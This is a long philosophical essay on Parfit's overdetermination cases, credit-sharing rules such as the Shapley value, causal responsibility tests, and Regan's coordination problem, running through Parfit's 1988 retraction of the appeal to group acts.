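The phrase "all the credit" suggests that credit is a fixed stock, so that whatever the mother gets must come out of the donor's part. This is a sensible way to think about money. Suppose a town values a flood wall at $1 million, and the wall can't be built without all four of the firms working on it. If the town pays each firm the difference it made, it will pay $4 million. If five firms take part and any four would have been enough, no single firm made a difference, so the town will pay nothing and may find no builders next time. People who design rules for sharing rewards therefore usually require the shares to add up to the value of the result.

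The best-known rule of this kind is the Shapley value, which Sempere recommends. It averages what each member adds to the result over every order in which the members could join. In any one order, each member is credited only with what they add to the earlier members' result, so the credits sum to the total, and the averages do too. If the two donors had reported their Shapley values, each would have claimed half a life, and the evaluator could have added the reports without counting the life twice.

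Praise and blame differ from money, because praising one person does not leave less praise for the next. Parfit remarks that there is no fixed quantity of blame to share out, and adds that the blame people deserve should not simply match the harm that each predictably does, whether we measure it by the average or the marginal effect. In the same draft he prefers what he calls the Kantian View, on which blame depends on what a person intended and tried to do. If two men attempt murder and one fails through luck, he thinks they are equally guilty. In a note he goes further and says that because even our intentions depend on luck, nobody deserves anything. If praise works the same way as blame on the Kantian View, a donor whose net goes to a boy who would have lived anyway deserves as much praise as the donor whose net saved a life, and the mother's credit does not reduce what either of them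 deserves.

Rewards are harder to settle when no individual made a difference. Suppose a government has promised $1 million for the death of a tyrant, and the bullets of a ten-man firing squad all hit him at once. Any one of the bullets would have killed him. A rule that pays people for the difference they made gives each soldier nothing, although the squad did what the government wanted. The natural solution is to pay the squad, since together they killed him, and let them divide the money. Dividing it by Shapley value gives each soldier $100,000.

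Paying each soldier for the chance of making a difference does not solve the problem either. If three soldiers each have an even chance of hitting, the chance that at least one hits is seven in eight. A soldier's shot makes a difference only if it hits and the other two miss, which has a chance of one in eight. The three soldiers' chances of making a difference add up to three in eight, so the government would pay less than half of what the squad's help was worth.

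However, people who receive a share of the result may choose whatever gives them the largest share. If Parfit's five rescuers were paid this way, the fifth would earn twenty lives' worth of reward for joining the others on the platform but only ten for saving the other ten people. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, ask whether a better rule could avoid such effects by considering what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. In their model, a creator can reach a result by several routes, which may differ in total value and in how much each person contributes. A credit rule is incentive compatible if a creator who could contribute on at least one route always gets the most credit by choosing a route with the greatest total value.

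They prove that no such rule can also meet three conditions of fairness:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total value of the route taken.
- Nullity: someone who would contribute nothing on any route gets nothing.
- Submodularity: credit has diminishing returns, so overlapping contributions do not earn extra credit when we consider them together.

A rule for assigning credit that ignores the routes not taken can reward the wrong choice. Suppose a software engineer can build a feature with a free library or write her own version. Using the library produces 100 units of value, all due to the library's author, while writing her own produces 1. Under efficiency and nullity, such a rule gives her no credit for using the library and 1 unit for writing her own. The difference in value between the two routes can be as large as we like.

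The other step shows that under any rule with efficiency and submodularity, credit cannot depend on the routes not taken. We can split the record of what everyone could have contributed into one part about the route taken and another about the other routes. The second part adds no value on the route taken, so under efficiency it earns nobody any credit. Submodularity then implies that nobody can get more credit from the full record than from the first part alone. Nobody can get less either, because the credits have to add up to the same total in both cases.

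This covers far more than the Shapley value. Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that the Shapley value for the route taken is the only rule left if we replace submodularity with the stricter condition of additivity and require equal credit for equal contributions. But they assume that the creator wants only credit. Someone who wants the best result can compare the totals and ignore the credit, as Parfit recommends.

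People who do care about their share can still have the right incentive if the rule drops submodularity. Doron-Arad and Mossel describe a rule that divides the value of the route taken equally among everyone who could have contributed on any route. They compare it to citing relevant earlier work without saying how much each piece contributed. Applied to the First Rescue Mission, the rule counts all five rescuers and all the lives saved anywhere. The fifth rescuer gets 20 (a fifth of 100) if he stands on the platform and 22 (a fifth of 110) if he goes to save the other ten, so he does better for himself by leaving. Each of the other four also gets 22, which includes a share of the ten lives they did nothing to save.

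## Can an act matter if the result would have been the same without it?

The ten soldiers who killed the tyrant all hit him at once, and any one of the bullets would have been enough. If they had shot an innocent man instead, each soldier could truthfully say that the man would have died even if he had not fired. Parfit's (C6) supports this excuse, because it counts an act as harming someone only if he is worse off than he would otherwise have been. Parfit keeps (C6) but rejects another assumption the excuse needs, that when we judge an act by its effects, we need to look only at what that one act does. This is the second mistake on his list in *Five Mistakes In Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. Of the two kinds of case that led him to reject it, overdetermination is the harder, because no single act changes the result.

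### Cases One, Two and Three

Parfit imagines three cases in which he is killed. In Case One, X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. By (C6), neither of them harms him, because he would have died from the other's bullet anyway. Parfit keeps (C6) and adds (C7): an act that harms nobody may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Likewise, someone may have a duty to do something that benefits nobody by itself if it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. X and Y act wrongly because together they kill him. Parfit thinks non-consequentialists should accept (C7) too, since a moral theory on which neither shooter acts wrongly is implausible.

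In Case Two, X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that would kill him painfully within a few minutes. Before the poison takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. Y's act shortens his life by a few minutes but spares him a painful death, so on balance it is not worse for him, and by (C6) Y does not harm him. X does not harm him either, because Y would have killed him anyway. (C7) again implies that both act wrongly, since Parfit would have lived if both had acted differently.

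Parfit uses Case Three to defend the claim that Y can kill him without harming him, which may still seem absurd. X poisons him as before, but Y can now save another person's life by an act that will unavoidably kill Parfit, at once and painlessly. Y does this because he knows Parfit is about to die anyway. If Y held back, two people would die instead of one, so Parfit thinks Y ought to act as he does. But Y's act affects Parfit in the same way as in Case Two, so either both acts harm him or neither does. X does harm Parfit in Case Three, because Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him. Parfit therefore calls X "the real murderer", although Y does the killing.

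| | If only X had acted differently | If only Y had acted differently | If both had acted differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Parfit dies | Parfit dies | Parfit lives |
| Case Two | Parfit dies | Parfit dies | Parfit lives |
| Case Three | Parfit lives | Parfit dies | Parfit lives |

The last column creates a difficulty for Parfit's claim that X and Y together harm him in Case Two because he would have lived if both had acted differently. The same is true in Case Three, yet Y does nothing wrong there. He would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore adds (C8), which defines the group that together harms or benefits people as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm or benefit by all acting differently. This group is X and Y in Cases One and Two, and X alone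 in Case Three.

Chappell describes a case like the third. Sam is about to kill someone, and Jane can save another innocent person only by killing Sam's victim first, so she does. If she would not have killed the victim without Sam's threat, then Sam alone is the smallest group, and only he acts wrongly. If she would have killed the victim anyway, she and Sam are the smallest group, and Chappell takes Parfit's principle to imply that both act wrongly.

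This is an odd result for a principle about effects. Imagine two Janes who fire the same shot, on the same evidence, and save the same life. They differ only in what they would have done if Sam had stayed at home. We may learn something about their characters from this difference, but it is hard to see how it could make one shot right and the other wrong on the basis of their effects. Parfit could reply that (C7) implies only that an act *may* be wrong if it belongs to such a set, and that saving a life makes Jane's act right either way. He would then need to say how much belonging to the set counts against an act, which (C7) and (C8) do not specify.

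### Five people on a platform

In the Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on the platform whose lift needs the weight of four. None of them makes a difference, because the other four would have saved the hundred miners. Parfit still holds that the five together save them, but he notices that (C8) does not imply this. Under (C8), the group that saves the miners is the smallest one whose absence would have doomed them. Such a group needs at least two members, since the lift would have worked with any one person missing. Five people form ten pairs, so ten groups tie as the smallest. None of these pairs is a good candidate, because two people could not have raised the lift by themselves.

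Parfit says that cases like this call for a further claim. The trouble is wider than the Third Mission, however. Suppose that n people come and the lift needs k of them. A group could have doomed the miners only if its absence left fewer than k people, so the smallest such group has n − k + 1 members, and any n − k + 1 of the people will do. With a lift that needs four, the ties look like this:

| People on the platform | Members of a smallest group | Number of smallest groups |
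|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 |
| 7 | 4 | 35 |

The top row is the Second Rescue Mission, where Parfit wanted to say that each of the four saves a hundred lives with the help of the others. Under (C8), each of them alone counts as a smallest group that saves the miners, so four groups tie. There is a single smallest group only when k is one, meaning that each person would have been enough alone, and that group is everybody who took part. (C8) therefore gives a clear answer for the two shooters and the ten soldiers, because each of their bullets was enough to kill.

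The natural repair is to count everyone who belongs to at least one of the tied groups. All five people on the platform then count as saving the miners, but Astaire does not, because if he and one rescuer had both stayed away, the other four would still have raised the lift.

The repair also needs a different reading of "smallest". Suppose that a man who weighs as much as two people stands on the platform with three people of ordinary weight, and the lift needs the weight of four. If the heavy man had stayed away, the miners would have died, so he alone is the smallest group, and the others seem to have had no part in the rescue. Yet the lift would also have failed if any two of the others had stayed away. It is better to look for groups with no spare member, meaning that the result would not have occurred without the group, but would have occurred if any one member had taken part after all.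 The heavy man is one such group, and each pair of the others is another, so all four people count.

### The full water-cart

Revising the view to count every helper creates a new problem, because some people should not have helped. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a cart that holds a thousand pints of water for wounded men in the desert. A thousand people have each poured in a pint, and the men will share the water equally but still be thirsty. You arrive with one more pint. If you add it, a pint will overflow and run down a drain.

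You clearly have no reason to pour, even though Parfit concludes that you would belong to the group that helps the men if you did. Your pint would add nothing to what they drink, but he points out that once you have poured, the same is true of everyone else's. If any one of the other thousand had kept his pint, yours would have filled the gap. So if making no difference kept you out of the group, it would keep everybody out, and nobody would have helped the men. Since members can make no difference, the prospect of membership does not by itself give anyone a reason to join.

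You and the others have reason to believe different things. They did not expect you, and each had good reason to think that the men would get the most water if all thousand poured. You can see that the cart is full. Parfit claims in (C13) that someone who believes that a group is too large, or would be if he joined, has no moral reason to join it. A group is too large if one or more of its members could have refrained without reducing the benefit. In your case, the thousand are exactly enough, so the group becomes too large only if you join.

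(C13) also gives the right answer in the First Rescue Mission, even on the reading where the fifth rescuer stays away if Parfit comes. On that reading, only four people are on the platform, and the lift needs all of them. But if Parfit had not come, the fifth rescuer would have taken his place, and the same miners would have lived. The group is therefore too large by Parfit's definition, because its size in this sense depends on who is waiting to join it as well as on who is in it.

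Parfit assumes that you know enough others will help, but people often have to guess. Suppose that a fifth rescuer can save ten people elsewhere, and that each of the other four has an independent 90% chance of reaching the platform. He makes a difference there only if exactly three of them arrive, which has a probability of 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.29. Going to the platform therefore has an expected benefit of about 29 of the hundred lives at stake there. He should go, even though there is about a two in three chance that all four arrive and he isn't needed. If each of the others has a 99% chance of arriving, the expected benefit drops to about four lives, and he should save the ten. So even when he believes that the group will probably be too large if he joins, he has to weigh the chance that it will not be.

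(C13) covers only groups that benefit people, and Parfit could not simply extend it to harm. Suppose in Case One Y knows that X is about to fire and cannot miss. If Y fires too, the group of killers will be too large, since one of them could have refrained without reducing the harm. A version of (C13) for harm would then imply that Y has no moral reason not to shoot. To avoid this, Parfit has to treat groups that harm differently from groups that benefit. A killer who knows his bullet is redundant still acts wrongly, even though a rescuer who knows his help is redundant has no reason to give it. If (C7) explains the killer's guilt, it is not clear why it gives the rescuer no reason to help.

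### Does the set bring participation back?

Eggleston makes a related charge, mentioned earlier in connection with equal shares, that the First Rescue Mission rules out giving participation any moral weight, but (C7) gives it weight again. On his account, to say that participation matters is to say that it is one morally relevant factor among others, including the difference the act makes, so it doesn't have to decide every case. In Case One no other factor is present, so participation settles the question.

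Eggleston considers a defence of (C7) that depends on how we describe the set of acts. Suppose the relevant set consists of four other people standing on the platform and Parfit saving ten people elsewhere. That set saves 110 lives, and anyone who wants to belong to it should leave the platform. Eggleston replies that, read this way, (C7) no longer implies that participation matters, so Parfit's critics cannot cite it as a principle that does. But someone who joins the others because of a principle that does imply that participation matters still makes the wrong choice, just as he would if he believed that by joining he would save fifteen more lives than he could alone. Another problem with the defence is that Parfit has to compare the totals of 110 and 100 to know which set to belong to, and after that he does not need the set.

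Eggleston finds some support in American tort law for participation. According to a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1965, when several causes together produce an indivisible harm, such as a death, each is responsible for all of it, even if one alone would have been sufficient. X and Y would therefore each be liable for the whole harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters shot at a quail and a third hunter was hit, perhaps by only one of them. The court held both liable for the whole injury unless one of them could prove that he had not caused it. Eggleston admits that legal liability is only a rough guide to moral guilt.

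The law supports Eggleston's case less than it seems to. The court in *Summers* lacked proof, whereas in Case One we know exactly what both shooters did. The general rule also has a good justification that does not depend on participation, because if the law excused redundant killers, two people could kill with impunity by firing together. Eggleston observes that the court justified its decision partly by what would follow from deciding otherwise, and he thinks the view that participation matters suits rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best results. A rule can be good because of how people behave under it, even if a particular redundant shot does no harm.

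Petersson thinks Eggleston has overlooked a third possibility. An act that makes no difference to a harm can still have a causal connection with it, beyond merely belonging to a set with certain other acts. X's bullet would have killed Parfit if Y had missed. Petersson says that such an act tends to cause the death, by which he means a process under way on this occasion, not a statistic about what shootings usually do. Ice that starts to give under a skater is tending to break, even if the skater reaches the bank in time. On this account, X and Y belong to the set because of what each bullet is doing, and we need not suppose that being one of a group is bad in itself.

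Petersson supports this with the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland. So many boats were fishing that each crew could perhaps have said truthfully that the cod would have disappeared just as fast without it. If we still want to blame a crew, we have to say what makes it one of those who destroyed the stock. It must be that the crew caught cod, not that it belonged to the fishermen's union, for example, since many of the people involved may have had nothing else in common. Petersson also describes a man who eats bad salmon and then has an unrelated brain haemorrhage, which kills him at exactly the moment the poisoning would have. The poisoning and the haemorrhage were each bad for him, although neither made a difference, and nobody would say that the haemorrhage participated in anything.

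His account also deals better than (C8) with the two Janes. A referee raised a similar case in which X's shot would have been enough to kill but also saves someone else's life. Petersson answered that X acts rightly, but that the shot's tendency to kill would have made it wrong if X could have saved the other person by an act without that tendency. On this account both Janes act rightly, because their shots have the same effects and tendencies, and it does not matter what either would have done if Sam had been absent.

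Petersson's reply to Eggleston shows that someone can reject the second mistake without valuing participation for its own sake. But the fifth rescuer's weight presses on the levers, in the same way that X's bullet enters the body, and it would raise the lift if one of the others stepped off. If a redundant tendency to kill makes an act wrong, a redundant tendency to save should count in favour of joining the rescue. We saw that this reason can hardly be worth as much as K's arm, yet in Case One the matching tendency to do harm has to be enough to make X and Y murderers. Petersson has removed the contradiction, but someone who accepts his account still has to explain why a redundant tendency to kill counts for so much and a redundant tendency to save for so little.

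Part of the explanation may be that real killers are rarely sure that the others will succeed. If Y thinks there is a one in ten chance that X will miss, then firing adds a tenth of a death in expectation, and (C6) is enough to explain why he acts wrongly. Frank Jackson, who denied that the second mistake is a mistake, stressed this uncertainty. Petersson answers that some people, such as the cod fishermen, may be right that their acts change nothing.

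### Can a group harm anyone, by Parfit's own test?

Petersson's further objection concerns the phrase "together harm". (C6) compares what happened with what would have happened without the act, other things being equal. To apply it to the pair of shots, we have to imagine that the pair did not occur. But the pair fails to occur if either shot is missing, and the situation closest to the real one is that either X or Y fires alone. Parfit still dies in that situation, so by the test in (C6), the pair harms him no more than either shot does. If X acts wrongly, it cannot be because his act belongs to a set that harms in that sense.

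Parfit avoids this by asking what would have happened if *all* the members had acted differently. Petersson thinks it is arbitrary to insist on "all", but there is some reason for it. We still say that a man harmed his victim by shooting him even if he would otherwise have used a knife, because we compare the shooting with the other things he could have done, including leaving the victim alone. X and Y could also have left Parfit alone, if both had held their fire. Still, Petersson is right that Parfit's test is a new principle about groups and does not follow from (C6).

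Petersson (2018) returned to the point by imagining that he submits a paper to the *Journal of Over-Determination*. The journal rejects any paper that one of its two reviewers wants to reject, and both want to reject his. Neither report alone makes him worse off, but he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that the two together must therefore have harmed him. He would keep the simple comparison in (C6) and accept that some harmful events have no harmer. He argues that this changes less than we might fear about who acted wrongly and who is responsible.

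Others have tried to keep the idea of group harm by improving (C8). In 2021, Jedenheim Edling reported that many commentators find Parfit's version inadequate and that the philosopher Neil Feit has revised it to deal with the difficulties. *Plural harm*, a 2023 paper by Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg, argues that the best-known versions of this strategy fail. By 1988, Parfit had withdrawn his argument that appealed to sets of acts.

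### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal theorists have a test for causes that makes Petersson's causal connection more exact. Someone helps to cause a result if her act is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for it. X's and Y's shots both pass, because each is a sufficient set by itself and is necessary to that set. On the platform, any four people are sufficient and each is necessary to the four, so all five pass. Your overflowing pint also passes, because it and 999 of the others would fill the cart.

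The repaired version of (C8) counts these same people. To see why, suppose that extra helpers never spoil a result and that nobody's act depends on anyone else's. Suppose also that Nora belongs to a group without which the result would not have happened, and that the group has no spare member. Then the people outside the group would have produced the result with Nora but not without her. Together with her they form a sufficient set, and she is a necessary element of it.

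The proof also works in the other direction. Suppose Nora is necessary to some sufficient set. If she and everyone outside that set had stayed away, the result would have failed. Keeping Nora out, we let the outsiders back in one at a time, as long as the result still fails. When no more can return, the people left out, including Nora, form a group without which the result fails. This group has no spare member, because the result would occur if any one of them came back. So Nora belongs to the kind of group that the repaired (C8) requires.

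The two tests give different results in Case Three, which breaks one of the assumptions because Y's act depends on X's. Y's act is enough to kill Parfit, so Y passes the legal test. (C8) excludes Y because he would not have acted if X had not poisoned Parfit. Both results are reasonable answers to different questions, since Y causes the death but does nothing wrong. Case Two shows that the legal test also depends on how we describe the result. X's poison is enough to kill Parfit that evening, but not at the moment he actually dies. Petersson, borrowing from the philosopher David Lewis, treats the time and manner of a death as part of what its cause explains, and so concludes that only Y causes it.

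Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt the test to several agents who act under uncertainty. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the strategies of some group of other agents leave a chance that it will not happen, but adding her strategy guarantees it. This test determines only whether an agent is responsible, so they use the Shapley value to measure how responsible each agent is.

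Their example is a crash between two self-driving cars at a snowy junction, after neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with a chance of 0.2, and the second with a chance of 0.6. One car stopping is enough to prevent the crash. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib keep that group's actual choices fixed and let the remaining cars do their best to avoid a crash. The chance of a crash is 1 with both choices fixed, 0.6 with only the first car's, 0.2 with only the second's, and 0.12 with neither. The two cars' degrees of responsibility are

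½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64 for the first car, and

½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24 for the second.

The first car is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The two figures add up to 0.88. Nobody is responsible for the other 0.12, because that is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked.

Under the same formula, X and Y are each responsible to degree one half in Case One, because either shot alone makes the chance of death 1. If X instead fires with ninety-nine friends, his degree of responsibility drops to one hundredth, although he does the same thing and could still have killed Parfit alone. Mu and Najib do not claim to be measuring moral responsibility. Their yes-or-no test is more useful than their degrees for deciding whether X acted wrongly, since X counts as responsible under that test however many others fire.

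## Should we ask what each person does or what the group does?

X and Y each change nothing by firing, although together they kill a man. People trying to do good can also end up in a situation that none of them can improve alone but that they could improve together. Suppose four people can save a hundred lives if all of them join a rescue, or fifty lives each if they work alone. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* raises this case as an objection to the counterfactual view. The case is the same as the Second Rescue Mission, except that each of the four, not only Parfit, could save fifty people elsewhere.

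| People who join | Saved by the joint rescue | Saved by people working alone | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If all four have joined, anyone who leaves alone lowers the number of people saved from 100 to 50. So each of them follows the counterfactual view by staying, even though they could save 200 people if all four worked separately. If two leave together, the total is still 100, so at least three have to leave before more people are saved. The share-of-the-total view does better here, because if all four followed it, they would each work alone.

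The blogger replies that if one person did not join, the others presumably wouldn't either. Staying away would then lead to 200 lives being saved instead of 100, so the counterfactual view recommends it. A real rescue might well go like this, since three people waiting on a platform that needs four would soon see that they were wasting their time and leave to save fifty each.

But as with Sempere's twenty people, the answer depends on whether the others respond to what I do. The blogger accepts that if they will stand on the platform whatever happens, I should join them. (The post gives the totals with and without me as 200 and 100, but on its own figures they are 100 and 50, since the other three give up their separate rescues either way.) This is correct advice for one person in that position. But if all four will stand there whatever the others do, a hundred people die whom they could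 have saved. The blogger thinks that every apparent counterexample disappears when we work out what would have happened otherwise, but this one does not.

I may not know how the others would respond if I left. Suppose there is a chance p that all three would go and work alone, and that otherwise they would stay and save nobody. Leaving then saves 50 + 150p people on average, and staying saves 100, so I should leave if p is more than one third.

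### Regan's objection

The same problem can arise with only two people. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post, describes Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or not. The amount of good they produce depends on both of them:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, the result is 6. Neither Whiff nor Poof could individually have done better, because pushing alone would have produced nothing. Both have therefore followed act consequentialism, although together they could have produced 10. In *Five Mistakes In Moral Mathematics*, Parfit gives a table of the same form, with the words "best", "second-best" and "bad" in place of the numbers, and says that consequentialism is indeterminate in such cases if we apply it only to single acts. Two different pairs of choices satisfy it, and one pair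 is worse than the other.

The case is the centrepiece of Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), which Parfit read in manuscript for the publisher. Regan thinks utilitarians have been trying to respect both the intuition that each individual should produce the best consequences possible in his circumstances and the intuition that any group should do the same in its circumstances. Act consequentialism satisfies the intuition about individuals. It is also compatible with the group producing the best result it can, since no member could then improve on that result by acting differently alone. But it does not guarantee that result, and Regan complains that writers on the subject seldom distinguish being compatible with the best result from guaranteeing it.

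We could try to guarantee the best result by requiring everyone to do their part in whatever pattern of acts would be best if everyone followed it. Whiff and Poof would then both push. But if Poof is not going to push, this rule still requires Whiff to do so, and the result is 0 instead of the 6 they would get if neither pushed. Regan wanted a theory that works however many people follow it, so that its followers always produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He called this property adaptability. He proved that no theory of the traditional kind, which asks people to choose between acts without regard to how they reach their decisions, has this property.

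His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, has two steps. Each person should find out who else is willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences, and then do his part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If Poof will not co-operate, Whiff is in a group of one and should not push. If both will co-operate, both should push.

A reader of the blog post objected that building a procedure into a moral theory can backfire. If the button works only for a moment, two people who stop to identify each other as co-operators will miss the chance, while two act utilitarians might at least push it by luck. Regan admits that his theory has a defect, and Parfit complains that it cannot fully explain how people manage to co-operate. Regan also says he is mainly concerned with theory, not practice, because the rival forms of utilitarianism tend to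 lead to much the same advice once their defenders have made allowances for real life.

Parfit's answer in 1984 was simpler. In (C9), he claims that someone who has done the best act open to him may still not have done what he ought. That person should have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better. If he did, and he could have persuaded the group to do better, then he ought to have persuaded it.

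The condition about persuasion means that (C9) adds less than it seems to. Persuading someone is itself an act with effects. If Whiff could have got Poof to push by calling out to him, then staying silent was not the best act open to Whiff, and we can say so without mentioning groups. If Poof would not have listened, (C9) does not apply to Whiff. Two people who are both too stubborn to listen can therefore settle for 6 without violating (C9), even though Parfit says that it requires both people in his table to choose the better option. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* makes a similar point in reply to a reader who thought that communication would solve the problem. Whiff and Poof might discuss it and then, perversely, both not push, and each would still have done the best he could, given what the other did.

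### "The mistake was mine"

Four years later, Parfit gave up the appeal to groups in "What We Together Do", a draft dated 29 March 1988 that he described as very rough, especially towards the end. He wrote of the second mistake on his list that "the mistake was mine", because we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together.

His argument depends on the distinction between objective rightness, which depends on all the facts, and subjective rightness, which depends on the evidence. He first considers Regan's objection at the objective level, where he says act consequentialism may not be at fault. When Whiff asks what he should do, Poof's choice is part of the circumstances, so if Poof is not pushing, Whiff should not push either.

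If we still want to say that something has gone wrong, Parfit suggests adding the claim that *we* act rightly only if we produce the best outcome we could. When we ask what both people should do, we don't treat either person's choice as part of the circumstances. So if neither of them pushes, each acts rightly but together they act wrongly. Parfit remarks that the one sentence he adds takes the place of the second half of Regan's book.

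Parfit thinks that a group can act wrongly even if none of its members does. This may seem impossible, and he agrees that some properties don't work this way, since a group of old people cannot be young. But a group of weak people can be strong, and he thinks that acting wrongly is like being strong in this respect. His claim is only about objective wrongness and doesn't make anyone guilty. He thinks that only individuals can deserve blame, so if each member is blameless, there is no further blame for the group.

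The philosopher Toby Ord proposed much the same thing in a comment under *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, saying that Whiff and Poof together ought to push, although it may not be true of either that he ought to. The post's author found it unclear what force an "ought" could have when it applies to a set of people, since sets do not make decisions. Parfit had seen this difficulty, and says in a note that if it makes no sense to treat a group as a moral agent, we cannot extend act consequentialism to groups, but we also cannot complain that it doesn't cover what groups should do.

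None of this helps Whiff to decide. Parfit says this is no objection, because subjective rightness is what guides our choices, and he thinks act consequentialism needs no addition as an account of subjective rightness. Only individuals make decisions. When we say that a committee has decided something, we are applying a rule to its members' decisions. So each person should maximise expected benefit, given what he has reason to think the others will do.

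Parfit thinks that Regan's case is then easy. Even if Whiff thinks that Poof is equally likely to push or not, the expected benefit is 5 if Whiff pushes and 3 if he doesn't. Whiff should push unless he thinks the chance that Poof will push is below three in eight.

The four rescuers have an easy decision too. Suppose I think each of the others has an independent chance q of going to the platform, and that they won't respond to what I do. If I go there, I add a hundred lives to the total only if all three others come, so my expected benefit is 100 × q³ lives. If I work alone, I add fifty. I should therefore join only if q³ is more than a half, which means each of the others must be more than about 79 per cent likely to come. Unless the rescuers have good evidence that the others are going to the platform, all four should work alone, and they will save two hundred people.

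Treating the others as equally likely to go either way does not always lead to the best result. Suppose that each rescuer could save only twenty people alone. The best result is now for all four to join, which saves a hundred people rather than eighty. But if a rescuer thinks that each of the others is as likely to come as not, the expected number of people he saves is 12.5 if he joins and twenty if he doesn't. He should join only if he has reason to think that each of the others is more than about 58 per cent likely to come.

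Parfit recognises that this reasoning may seem circular. I should do what is best given what you will do, but you are deciding in the same way. So I can't predict your choice until I know what our theory implies, and that depends on my prediction. His way out comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people can often meet without communicating if one option stands out, or is "salient". When pairs of people can win a prize by both calling heads or both calling tails, most people call heads. Heads is no better than tails, but each person expects the other to choose it.

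An option can also stand out for being worse than the others. Parfit imagines two rescuers who must each choose one of three acts. They save nine people if both do A, ten if both do B, ten if both do C, and nobody if they choose differently. If they guess between B and C, they have an even chance of matching, so they save five on average. But A stands out as the only act that would save nine, so if both know what kind of problem they face, they will choose A and save nine. In Regan's case, the best outcome stands out, and each person can predict that the other will aim for it.

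Parfit adds that egoists could solve these problems in the same way if their interests coincided, so the solution does not depend on a co-operative moral theory. This seems right, but it does not give Regan what he asked for. What stands out to people depends on their habits and their knowledge of each other, and does not follow from the theory they accept. If different options stand out to different people, act consequentialists may fail to coordinate.

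Parfit accepts that his theory can lead to a bad result. A credible joker might convince each of two people that the other will choose the second-best option, and both would then choose it too. Rule consequentialists who ignored the joker would do better. But Parfit thinks that people who ignore evidence about what others will do lose more often than they gain, and that no other theory would do better overall in coordination problems. He does not argue for this at length, and a policy of following the evidence could still be worse in a line of work where people were often mistaken about one another.

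### Slopes, valleys and peaks

Parfit next treats outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. He considers two people who are both doing A when they could both do B, and finds four possibilities. The numbers here are invented.

| Landscape | Both do A | One does A, the other B | Both do B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Flat valley | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lower peak | 6 | 0 | 10 |
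| Twin peaks | 10 | 0 | 10 |

On a slope, either person can make things better by switching to B, so they reach the top if each does what is best. Parfit compares this to Mount Fuji, where every path upwards leads to the summit. In a flat valley, nothing changes if only one of them switches. On a lower peak, things get worse if only one switches. Whiff and Poof are on a lower peak if neither pushes. On twin peaks, the two people are already as high as they can be, and their only difficulty was choosing the same peak.

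Parfit notes that on such a diagram each person moves along a row or a column, like a rook in chess, and only the two together can move diagonally, like a queen. The four rescuers on their platform are at a lower peak of 100. They are one step from 50, and the summit of 200 is beyond it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit used "overdetermination" for flat valleys and "coordination problem" for lower peaks. He later thought it was a mistake to contrast them. In both, neither person could have reached the best outcome alone, so it was overdetermined that they would miss it, and in both they needed to act together to reach it. But a person who switches to B on a lower peak may do harm, while in a flat valley he can't, because B makes things better if the other person switches too and makes no difference otherwise.

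A small burden on each person is enough to turn a flat valley into a lower peak. If a candidate is going to lose by a wide margin, one more vote for her changes nothing, so the voters are in a flat valley. But if we count the half-hour it takes to vote, each extra voter makes the outcome slightly worse, so they are on a lower peak.

### The two shooters again

X and Y, who fire at Parfit at the same moment, are in a flat valley. In 1988, Parfit says he should have claimed only that they together act wrongly, in the objective sense. Neither acts wrongly individually in that sense, because neither shot made things worse. To decide whether each man acted wrongly in the ordinary sense, which implies blame, Parfit asks what each had reason to believe.

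Suppose first that it was a coincidence. Each man meant to kill Parfit and did not know that anyone else was about to shoot. Each had reason to believe that his shot would shorten a man's life, so each acted wrongly, and we can explain why without mentioning the other.

Now suppose they planned the killing together. When they made the plan, the death was not yet overdetermined, since neither would have fired without the other's agreement. By agreeing, each made it likely that the other would shoot. Under act consequentialism, each man was wrong to agree, even if he was not wrong to pull the trigger later.

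The last possibility is that they made no plan but each expected the other to fire. If there is any chance that Y will change his mind or miss, X ought to hold his fire, since this may save a life and can't make things worse.

That leaves the case in which each man has reason to be certain that the other will fire. Parfit says we must then ask why they fired. They may have been obeying orders, or each may have wanted to spare the other from being the only killer. He says people who act on such motives may deserve blame, depending on the details. But he no longer claims that either man acts wrongly because of the effects of what they do together.

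I think this is the weakest point in the draft. If two men each fire a bullet into an innocent person, most people would say that both commit murder, however certain each is that the other will not miss, and they would say so before asking about motives. Parfit can answer that almost nobody is that certain, and that our reaction comes from ordinary cases, where the killers are less certain. This may be true, but in 1984 he treated the verdict as something any plausible theory has to explain.

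Parfit is more convincing about overdetermined pollution. If enough people are already polluting a lake to kill all the fish, one household that pays to clean up its waste will save none of them. He counts this situation as a lower peak, and he does not think the household has to make the sacrifice.

### Jackson's defence of the second mistake

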